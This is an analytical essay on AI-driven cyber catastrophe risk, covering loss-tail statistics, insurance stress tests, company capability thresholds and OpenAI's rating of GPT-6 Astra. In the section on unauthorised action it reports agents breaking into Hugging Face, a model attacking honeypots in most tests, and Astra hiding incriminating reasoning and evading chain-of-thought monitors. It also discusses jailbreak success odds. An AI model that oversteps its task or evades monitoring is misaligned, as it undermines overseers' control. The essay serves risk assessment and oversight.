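Doubling the number of events doubles every row. The heavier tail multiplies the second row by 2.5 and the third by 6.3, and it raises the average more than doubling the number of events does. It leaves the first row unchanged, so an insurer that tracked only the number of $10 billion events would not detect it.

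If AI lets existing gangs run more of the same attacks, it mostly scales the curve. If it lets more people write an exploit that works on tens of millions of machines, or makes more companies dependent on one supplier, it probably changes the curve's shape. Defenders can also change the shape by using AI to repair flaws in widely used software, which removes some of the largest possible events but may hardly affect the number of small ones.

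### What past losses show about the tail

Published estimates of the tail disagree about whether it has a finite mean. Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010) studied the number of personal identities lost in each data breach and found an exponent of about 0.7, well below the 1 that a finite mean requires if losses have no upper limit. *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) found an even heavier tail, with an exponent that fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, but estimated a ceiling of about 200 million records per breach. Yahoo later admitted that hackers had taken data from all three billion of its accounts in 2013, so the ceiling was already too low by a factor of fifteen when it was estimated.

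*Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found no growth in the size or frequency of breaches over ten years of similar American data. It found that a lognormal distribution fitted breach sizes, which also produces occasional enormous values but always has a finite mean. Two distributions can fit the same few hundred breaches about equally well and still give very different probabilities for a breach ten times bigger than any in the data.

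These studies measure breaches by the number of records lost, and the distribution of financial losses may have a thinner tail. Losing ten times as many records rarely costs ten times as much, because one investigation and one set of lawyers can cover them all. If cost grows as the square root of the number of records, so that ten times as many cost about three times as much, a tail exponent of 0.7 for records becomes 1.4 for dollars, which makes the mean loss finite. However, data breaches may be a poor guide to losses from worms and blackouts.

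In GovAI's worm survey, the median superforecaster gave a probability of about 5% for a worm costing at least $10 billion and 0.1% for damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. A Pareto tail through both answers gives another estimate of alpha, about 0.85, but the respondents probably weren't thinking about exponents, and people are bad at telling 0.1% from 0.01%.

Catalogues of past catastrophes record financial losses directly. Johansmeyer's catalogue lists about twenty cyber catastrophes since 1998, which together cost roughly $300 billion after adjusting for inflation, about as much as natural disasters can cost in one bad year. Johansmeyer concludes that cyber catastrophes have been far smaller than people feared. One reason is that much of the damage, unlike flood damage to a city, is reversible, for example by restoring a company's data from a backup.

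The loss figures in such catalogues are unreliable, though. Soon after the MyDoom worm spread in 2004, a consultancy put its cost at about $38 billion, nearly four times the usual figure for NotPetya. If that is right, the worms of 2017 were not the most expensive ever, although GovAI's researchers thought they might be. Most estimates from MyDoom's time counted lost working time generously and have never been properly checked. The tail of any fitted loss distribution depends heavily on whether the largest known event cost $10 billion or $60 billion in today's money.

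It is also hard to learn much about the tail from so few events. Suppose ten attacks had each caused losses above $10 billion and none had reached $100 billion. The chance of none reaching $100 billion would be 73% if alpha were 1.5 and 44% if it were 1.1, so this record would be only weak evidence for the thinner tail (the higher alpha).

The usual estimate of alpha has a standard error of about alpha divided by the square root of the number of events. With ten events and an estimate of 1.3, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.1. The chance that a $10 billion event reaches $100 billion could then be from 0.8% to 32%. Distinguishing an alpha of 1.1 from one of 1.5 with reasonable confidence would require about 42 events above $10 billion, which would take more than 800 years at a rate of one every twenty years.

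*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". The paper focuses less on the exponent than on events missing from the event set. Johansmeyer's catalogue is good evidence against claims that attacks costing hundreds of billions of dollars were already likely in the years it covers, but it is much weaker evidence about the years after 2026, because attackers' abilities and the world's dependence on a few suppliers have both changed.

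### Scenarios from insurers and financial regulators

Without reliable estimates of the probability of extreme losses, insurers and regulators often choose a scenario and estimate only its cost. A cost estimate without a probability is of very little use for measuring risk. In 2023 Lloyd's published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That is about 350 times the usual estimate of NotPetya's cost, and it includes lost growth well beyond the companies attacked.

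The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran the most detailed recent exercise in May 2026. It simulated a crisis in real time, with new information arriving each week. In the scenario, described in CyberCube's *PRA DyGIST 2026 Response Center* (2026), attackers used AI-enhanced social engineering (tricking people into giving them access) to get into a software company and send its manufacturing customers an update containing ransomware. Factories stopped across North America and Europe. In the second week, the disruption spread to industries that depended on the factories, including energy, telecoms, retail and transport, and share prices fell.

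The loss was difficult to estimate even with the facts of the attack given. Some factories had switched off their systems as a precaution without being infected, and CyberCube warned that whether insurance covered them was as much a question of policy wording as of modelling. The length of the outage was also uncertain, and even accurate predictions of infections would not have resolved either question.

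The results appeared in November. The 25 participants represented more than 80% of the UK's general insurance sector, and none fell below its required capital, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, reduced gross losses across all the insured events by about 72%. The ransomware attack caused fairly modest gross losses, but its net losses were within the range of the simulated natural catastrophes, which suggests that reinsurers covered a smaller share of the cyber losses than of the storm and earthquake losses.

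Insurers' estimates of the cyber loss varied considerably and relied heavily on professional judgement. Several insurers struggled to find out which technology and suppliers their customers depended on. *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (Hughes, 2026) also reports that the PRA flagged weaknesses in cyber data. All these insurers were estimating the cost of the same event, so they disagreed only about its severity, and any disagreement about its probability would be additional.

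The exercise does not measure how much AI adds to the loss. In the scenario, the attackers use AI to get in, but the estimated loss would be the same if they had used an ordinary phishing email. To measure AI's contribution, insurers would also have to estimate the loss from a version of the attack without AI, with fewer victims or a slower spread.

Regulators plan more of these exercises. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that advances in AI agents and downloadable models are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, partly through shared technologies and providers. The Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms keep operating, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). G7 finance ministers have also approved rehearsals of AI attacks on banks,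 according to Sellers's *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026).

*Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) found that cyber insurance was still getting cheaper in October, despite warnings from JPMorgan's chief executive. The falling prices are some evidence that insurers had not seen a surge in claims, but they are poor evidence about the probability of extreme losses. Competition can also push prices down, and the risk of a rare loss barely affects annual claims until the loss occurs.

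### Why the insured loss is too small

An insurer's curve leaves out uninsured losses, which can be most of the total. A 2017 study by Lloyd's and the modelling firm Cyence estimated that an attack on a cloud provider would cause an average loss of $53 billion in an extreme case, of which about $8 billion would be insured. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that this cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of the loss.

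Even victims with a cyber policy may not be covered for the losses they suffer. In October 2026 hackers attacked refrigeration at 350 French supermarkets and destroyed food. Lucas (2026), in *French fridges hacked, food destroyed*, concludes that the cyber policies almost certainly won't pay. Cyber policies also commonly exclude failures of the power grid or the internet itself, so an insurer could lose almost nothing in the blackout that GovAI's researchers studied.

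War clauses remove some of the worst cases from insurance coverage. Insurers tried to use an old war exclusion to avoid paying the drug company Merck for losses from the NotPetya attack, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. By then Lloyd's had told its members to write new clauses, and since March 2023 their standalone cyber policies have had to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Only the most capable groups can carry out such attacks, which are among the most likely to cost $100 billion.

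Exclusions and limits also distort the shape of the loss curve. If 10,000 companies each have a $5 million limit, their insurers can't lose more than $50 billion, whether the attack costs the companies $60 billion or $6 trillion. An analyst who fitted a tail to insurance claims would find it thin, and could easily conclude that attacks are unlikely to cause extreme losses when the contracts had only capped the insurers' share of them.

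### Asking insurers to price disasters that have not happened

The US Treasury already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that it do the same for AI. The terrorism programme began in 2002, when Congress agreed to share the cost of extreme attacks with insurers. Since 2016 it has included a yearly "data call", in which officials describe an attack and each insurer calculates what it would owe. All but the smallest relevant insurers have had to take part since 2017.

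The 2026 scenario resembles an AI disaster. In it, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and, around the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. Insurers get the exact coordinates of the crash and are told to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours. They then estimate the total loss and divide it among themselves, their customers and the government. The estimated total for an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, was more than $240 billion.

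The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year and collects far more answers than a voluntary exercise. More than 700 insurers may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in Lloyd's scenarios in 2023. Carpenter and colleagues argue that repetition would also build expertise, and that underwriting would reduce exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters.

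That last argument seems weak, because in a data call insurers assume that the disaster has happened and estimate their losses. They don't estimate its probability, so their answers can't show that a scenario is too unlikely to worry about. Insurers also have money at stake when they sell a policy but not when they respond to a data call.

Seven hundred answers may provide little more information than a few if most insurers run the same scenario through the same model, because an error in that model would appear in most of the answers. CyberCube says that its models cover more than 70% of the world's cyber premiums and that three-quarters of the top 40 cyber insurers use them. The Treasury could reduce this problem by asking which model each insurer used and comparing results across models. It would also have to ask about uninsured losses separately, because otherwise the total would leave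 them out.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster might be global and might set off others, while a data call describes one place and one week. They reply that many of the final effects, such as a failed cloud provider, are the same whatever caused them. That is a good reason to try data calls for attacks on known infrastructure, though it helps less with disasters that nobody has thought to describe.

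Insurers are cautious about covering such losses. According to EconoFact, insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, and OpenAI reportedly could not buy as much cover as it might need. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from GovAI, argues that policies for AI risks with limits in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but it treats catastrophes such as the collapse of critical infrastructure separately.

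A market could provide the probability estimate that a data call leaves out. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, whose buyers earn extra interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to an independent index of its safety practices. If investors stood to lose everything in a disaster and demanded 6 percentage points above a safe rate, they would presumably think its yearly chance was below about 6%. Part of the extra interest would be their compensation for taking the risk. Their estimate would still rest on the same short history, but they would lose money if it was too low.

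## Cyber thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could fit a loss curve to the damage it might do. Most rely on capability thresholds, which they publish in their safety frameworks (their policies for handling the most severe risks). On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to cross the highest cyber threshold in its framework, and it released the model two days later.

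### How a test result becomes a decision

The process starts with a threat model, an account of who could use an AI model to cause severe harm and how. The company then chooses proxy tests, which stand in for an attack that nobody can safely run. It also sets an alert level below the capability threshold. A test result that reaches the alert level prompts a closer look. If the company then finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

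The gap between the alert level and the threshold has to cover all the progress models could make before the next assessment. Suppose a company thinks a score of 80% on some test corresponds to a dangerous ability, and that scores rise by at most 15 points between assessments. It can set the alert level at 65%. But if scores start to rise by 30 points, a model that scored 60% at the last assessment could reach 90% by the next one. Google may therefore test more often, or move its alert levels, when progress speeds up.

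Progress has been at least that fast. OpenAI's models' scores on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach "High", the lower of its two cyber thresholds. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. By September the newest models had saturated its capture-the-flag test, so OpenAI had dropped the test from the assessment.

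A model that fails easy puzzles despite having good tools and plenty of time probably can't break into a well-defended system, but a perfect score on the puzzles doesn't show that a model can. OpenAI acknowledges this in its governance framework, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. The company runs automated tests first, then "deep dives" such as expert-led attacks on real software. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and top management decides.

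### Arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous

Companies often leave parts of this reasoning unstated. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable, and engineers already write them for nuclear plants and aircraft. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a template for the simplest kind of cyber safety case, in which the developer argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards. The argument runs as follows:

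1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if neither familiar nor new kinds of attack pose one.
2. For familiar attacks, the developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person with no security expertise looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them.
3. Two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, serve as proxies. The pass mark is the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next class of attacker up.
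4. The developer tests the model and shows that it can't lift the non-expert to that level.
5. The developer shows that the testers got the best out of the model, and that it wasn't deliberately underperforming.

Nobody can test for new kinds of attack in advance, so the developer has to watch for them after release and be ready to withdraw the model.

Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways the argument could fail. The developer chooses the puzzles and has a commercial incentive to choose ones the model fails. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of attacks may be incomplete. A state might train the model on a private collection of flaws, and could then get more out of it than the testers did. After release, a new kind of attack might do its damage before the developer notices, and the developer has strong incentives to keep the model on the market.

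Under the template, the developer tests the model on at least the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to enable worse ones. That is sensible for a model that is weak at everything. But an expert may need help with only one difficult exploit, and the easiest test would miss a model that could write that exploit but is poor at guiding a beginner through a whole attack.

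Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If a case depends on five independent claims and the developer is 90% confident in each, it should be only 59% confident that the whole argument holds. The template treats each claim as either true or false, but proposes attaching probabilities in future.

Developers of the leading models can no longer use this argument from inability. Once a model can find and exploit zero-days in a popular browser, its developer has to argue either that safeguards prevent misuse or that the model will reliably behave well. Goemans and colleagues mentioned both alternatives but chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood. Evidence about safeguards is harder to gather because attackers keep looking for ways around them.

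### What the thresholds cover

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists its member companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Google kept its wording when it updated its framework in April, and OpenAI was still using its definition of Critical in September. The descriptions below are shortened and leave out Microsoft's two lowest levels.

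| Company | Level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | One level | Gives a moderately skilled person material help, beyond public research and tools, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Automated break-in, from start to finish, to a company-sized network that follows best security practice |
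| Meta | Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage from large-scale, long-running fraud and scams |
| Microsoft | High | Gives an attacker of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft | Critical | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in exploiting major flaws, or lets well-resourced experts use new strategies against hardened targets |
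| OpenAI | High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI | Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

The Forum classifies Meta's thresholds as outcome thresholds and the others as capability thresholds. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, whereas an outcome threshold depends on whether the model could help cause a particular harm. For example, a model may be able to write convincing scam messages in forty languages, but whether that leads to widespread losses also depends on how many criminals use it and how well banks detect fraud. Outcome thresholds are closer to the harm people care about, but they are harder to test before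 release.

In practice, the distinction is less clear than the labels suggest. A tester could stage Meta's Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 in a laboratory, so they work much like capability thresholds. Google's threshold is classed as a capability threshold, but testers need at least a rough estimate of expected harm to decide whether a model has crossed it.

Most of the companies worry about non-experts carrying out sophisticated attacks, and about models carrying out whole attacks alone. They pay less attention to the most skilled attackers. The Forum notes that frameworks generally don't discuss how well-resourced groups might use AI, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception. The companies also describe the help models give attackers with words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers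 have to judge for themselves what these words mean.

The Forum's list includes an Anthropic threshold for models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, but that entry predates version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no cyber threshold. One reasonable argument for omitting a threshold is that a skill that looks alarming this year may be routine for defenders next year, so a fixed description quickly becomes outdated. A company can also restrict a model without a threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But without one, outsiders can't know in advance what would make the company hold a model back, or show afterwards that it should have done so.

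### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It began isolating test environments, encrypting the model's weights and monitoring every Astra agent, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

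OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated tests that provided part of the evidence for the final rating. Astra solved 99.2% of a set of reverse-engineering tasks (working out what a program does without its source code) with four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested both models on 22 pieces of software modelled on software in its internal systems. Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days (previously unknown flaws), so the models couldn't have recalled them from training.

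Memory was a problem in one ExploitBench task, where Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different, published flaw in the same kind of software and used that to take control of the program.

The expert-led tests come closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents. The specialists could supervise for safety and check results, but not contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The specialists then realised that the test copy lacked some protections of the public version and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra had a working attack within 12 hours.

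These results may not meet the definition of Critical, which requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened systems and at every level of severity. OpenAI describes only two such attacks in detail. In Irregular's tests, Astra also found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it did not succeed against a fully hardened target. OpenAI doesn't report how many targets its experts tried or how often Astra failed. The specialists also pointed Astra at the public version of the browser, which a strict reader could count as human intervention, although they gave it no help with the attack.

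Still, OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher rating. A successful attack is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failed one, which may show only that the model needed more time or better tools. Rating a dangerous model too low could also do far more harm than delaying a safer one.

### Safeguards and release

In 2025, OpenAI committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

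Events in August only partly matched this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models intended for release. The pause came after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. Smaller-scale training continued, and OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August under new security requirements, then rated Astra using the old definition.

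The 2025 framework contains no Critical standard, so outsiders have nothing to compare the new requirements with. OpenAI could argue that these requirements were the safeguards it had promised to specify, and that a longer halt was therefore unnecessary. Its management decided that the safeguards were sufficient, relying partly on an internal report of which OpenAI has published only a summary.

OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitors check conversations and can block answers, and staff investigate suspicious accounts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. But a refusal rate per request is a poor guide to the chance of stopping a persistent attacker. If an attacker tried ten independent jailbreaks, each as effective as those in the tests, the chance of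 at least one getting past the model's refusals would be 59% for Astra and more than 99% for Sol. The other layers would stop some of the jailbreaks that got through, and repeated attempts might get the account suspended.

OpenAI released Astra widely but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and then to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. A vetted account is therefore much more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one, and OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who take over trusted accounts. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of unrestricted cyber requests.

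### What the rating implies about damage

OpenAI defines Critical capabilities as ones that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The rating specifies neither a probability nor an amount of damage, and OpenAI's four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September contain no estimate of how likely such an attack is. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of cyber harm, but the three tiers it published there describe abilities, and the top tier repeats the definition of Critical.

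The system card names three disasters that OpenAI considered: an exploit for a worm that could spread through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". For each, OpenAI assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. These are some of the inputs to an expected-harm model, but OpenAI hasn't published the remaining steps. Not all the scenarios match OpenAI's definition of severe harm, either. A $5 billion intrusion would fit the financial scenario, but it would be at most a fortieth of the "hundreds of billions" of dollars in that definition.

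The rating also describes the model before safeguards, whereas the danger to the public depends on what remains afterwards. Take three invented cases, each with the yearly chance of a $200 billion attack that the model adds:

| Model | Added chance per year | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, no safeguards | 2% | $4 billion |
| Critical, safeguards that prevent 95% of the added risk | 0.1% | $200 million |
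| High, downloadable without safeguards | 0.5% | $1 billion |

Here the downloadable model rated High is five times as dangerous as the protected model rated Critical. A company can use a rating to decide which safeguards to build, but not to rank the risk from released models.

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, objected that the framework generally didn't state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, which made it a weak commitment. Astra's release partly supports this objection. The company published a great deal about its safeguards, including their weaknesses, but didn't state what level of remaining risk would have led it to withhold the model.

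### When the model attacks without being asked

A model's hacking ability can cause harm even if nobody misuses it. OpenAI therefore assessed both the risk of malicious people using Astra and the risk of Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

Misuse and unauthorised action by AI agents require different estimates. The likelihood of misuse depends on how many attackers there are and how often they try, while the likelihood of unauthorised action depends on how many agents are running and how often one oversteps its instructions. If a company's customers run a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 leads to an attempted break-in, there will be ten attempts a day without any criminal involved. SaferAI's nine expected-harm scenarios all start with a human attacker, so they leave out harm from unauthorised action.

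*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only category in OpenAI's 2025 framework with a threshold that triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. These safeguards apply once a model reaches the High level, before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. A model that can escape its test environment or get around its monitors could also prevent OpenAI from detecting other dangers.

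Tests of behaviour therefore became part of the cyber assessment. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and added "honeypots", security systems that a model could try to break into instead of solving its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

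Finding no attempts is encouraging, but if there had been 100 honeypot tests, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. OpenAI designed the honeypots after the Hugging Face break-in, so they test for a kind of misbehaviour it already knew about. Six days after the release, OpenAI clarified that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that the results may reflect the model's awareness of being tested.

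Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol, which weakens the second line of defence. Monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Astra behaved better in tests than Sol, but OpenAI had become less able to check whether that behaviour was genuine.

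Monitoring can also be too slow to prevent harm. For internal use, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a problem, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An hour is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed for its first browser attack, but an agent that already has an exploit could do a lot of damage in that time. The public version of the monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes, and for some kinds of request it can't pause the model at all. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, which gives less cautious developers a reason to skip it.

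Google's cyber threshold covers only misuse, and it requires safeguards only for release outside the company. A separate threshold for "stealth and situational awareness" covers models that might get around basic oversight and undermine human control. A model that was excellent at hacking but below this second threshold could therefore run inside Google without either threshold requiring extra safeguards on its use. Google may well apply some anyway, and it recommends protecting the weights of such a model against theft. But OpenAI's experience in July suggests that hacking ability alone is a good reason to control a model before release.

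### When a rival has already released a similar model

Strict safeguards on a model prevent less harm once attackers can download an equally capable one. OpenAI and Google both allow for this through marginal-risk clauses, which let them consider other developers' models when setting safeguards.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google treats the abilities and safeguards of other public models as one factor when judging the remaining risk, but doesn't set these conditions.

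OpenAI may soon face such a case. If the lag of four or five months that AISI found on short hacking tasks also applied to Astra's abilities, an equivalent downloadable model would appear in January or February 2027.

Small increases in risk can add up. If ten developers each release a model that adds an independent 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, each could call its own contribution small, but the combined chance would be almost 10%. The real total would probably be lower, because an attacker who has one good model gains less from a second, but it would still be more than any single developer had considered. Marginal-risk clauses also let the least careful company set the baseline. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can follow a careless rival, but still let it lower its safeguards to just above the rival's level.

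Some companies define their thresholds relative to a baseline. Amazon counts only help beyond what public research and tools provide, so its threshold presumably becomes harder to cross each time someone publishes a stronger model. Google compares the harm with a world without generative AI, so its threshold stays fixed. By 2027 the same model could cross Google's threshold but not Amazon's, even if both companies tested it the same way.

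### Whether Astra would cross the other thresholds

Applying the other companies' thresholds to Astra's published results, before safeguards, gives an idea of how far apart they are. These are rough judgements:

| Threshold | Would Astra cross it? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Probably | A trial with moderately skilled people |
| Google | Unclear | An estimate of the harm Astra would add |
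| Meta, Cyber 1 | Unclear | Repeated attacks on a well-defended company network |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Possibly | A success rate, and a comparison with how fast defenders patch |
| Microsoft, Critical | Probably | A trial with low-skilled people |

Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds depend on what a person of limited skill could do with the model. Astra broke the browser without any expert ideas, so such a person could presumably get similar results. However, specialists set up the experiment, and nobody has published a trial of Astra with novices. Meta's Cyber 2 requires reliable exploitation, which one working attack doesn't establish. The Forum adds that companies use different tools and instructions to bring out a model's abilities, so even results on the same kind of test are hard to compare. Two models that their developers say have reached "Critical" therefore can't be assumed to be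 equally capable, let alone equally dangerous.

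## Deriving a limit from expected harm

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating without publishing how much damage the rating implies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most companies' thresholds also lack this information. Anterola and colleagues tried to address this by choosing a dollar limit and calculating how freely a company could release a model without exceeding it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a network of probabilities that would estimate how close a model is to a limit.

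### How much harm public access would add

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum standard that outsiders can check and any company can exceed. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and split it among ten kinds of attack, each with a number of attempts, a success rate and an average loss. They then assume that anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and estimate how many extra attempts this would cause and how many of those would succeed.

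In the example of phishing for passwords, 10% of 80 million attempts a year succeed without AI, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and 12% of those succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. The tiers in the table, AT1 to AT5, adapt RAND's scale to attacks on ordinary victims.

| Tier | Attack | Attempts a year without AI | Loss per success | Extra attempts | Success of extra attempts | Added harm a year |
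|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing for passwords | 80 million | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| AT1 | Common malware | 20 million | $20,000 | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| AT2 | Business email fraud | 2 million | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| AT2 | Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | $550,000 | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| AT3 | Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
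| AT3 | Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
| AT4 | Zero-day attacks on hardened organisations | 2,500 | $50 million | 5% | 1% | $60 million |
| AT4 | Attacks through a software supplier | 700 | $500 million | 5% | 1% | $180 million |
| AT5 | Critical infrastructure | 60 | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $7 million |
| AT5 | National-scale compromise | 12 | $10 billion | 2% | 0.1% | $2 million |

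The added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. To keep it under $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. A $500 million limit would allow 0.74%.

Nearly all these inputs are priors, the authors' own starting guesses, presented as illustrations. The exceptions are the $500 billion total and the 60% success rate, which is the share of runs that Mythos Preview finished on AISI's simulated corporate network. The authors chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion, so the split is not evidence about which attacks cost the most.

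The 60% is doubtful too, because nobody defends that network. When Anterola and colleagues multiply success rates for the separate steps of an intrusion, they get 8.4%. They took most of those rates from SaferAI's ransomware scenario. They note the sevenfold gap but don't resolve it.

### What the release condition changes

For each release condition, the authors multiply the harm under public access by a number for each attacker tier:

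| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $320 million |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $10 million |

The multiplier is the product of four fractions, plus a term for leakage, such as theft of the model. The fractions are the share of attackers who get access, the share of the model's ability they can use, how much they can use the model, and the share of misuse that monitoring misses. The multiplier for vetted customers varies most between attackers, because an amateur would rarely pass an identity check, while an intelligence service could pose as a legitimate company.

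Suppose 10% of attackers get an account, safeguards leave them 90% of the model's ability, usage limits halve what they can do, and monitoring misses 20% of misuse. The product is 0.9%. If leakage adds 0.5%, the total is 1.4%, just inside the 1.5% limit. If leakage adds 1%, the total is 1.9%, and the company is over the limit.

Anterola and colleagues did not base their multipliers on measurements. For attackers in tier AT3, they assume that vetting leaves 0.9% of the exposure. If it left 5%, vetted access would add about $1.05 billion a year in expected harm and fail the test. They describe the multipliers as targets for an audit, which would need to measure how often identity checks accept impostors, jailbreaks work and criminals take over customers' accounts.

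### How far the answer moves

Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different limits. The results for 8.4% success and for existing attackers are new calculations from the published inputs:

| Assumption | Added harm with public access | Exposure allowed under a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
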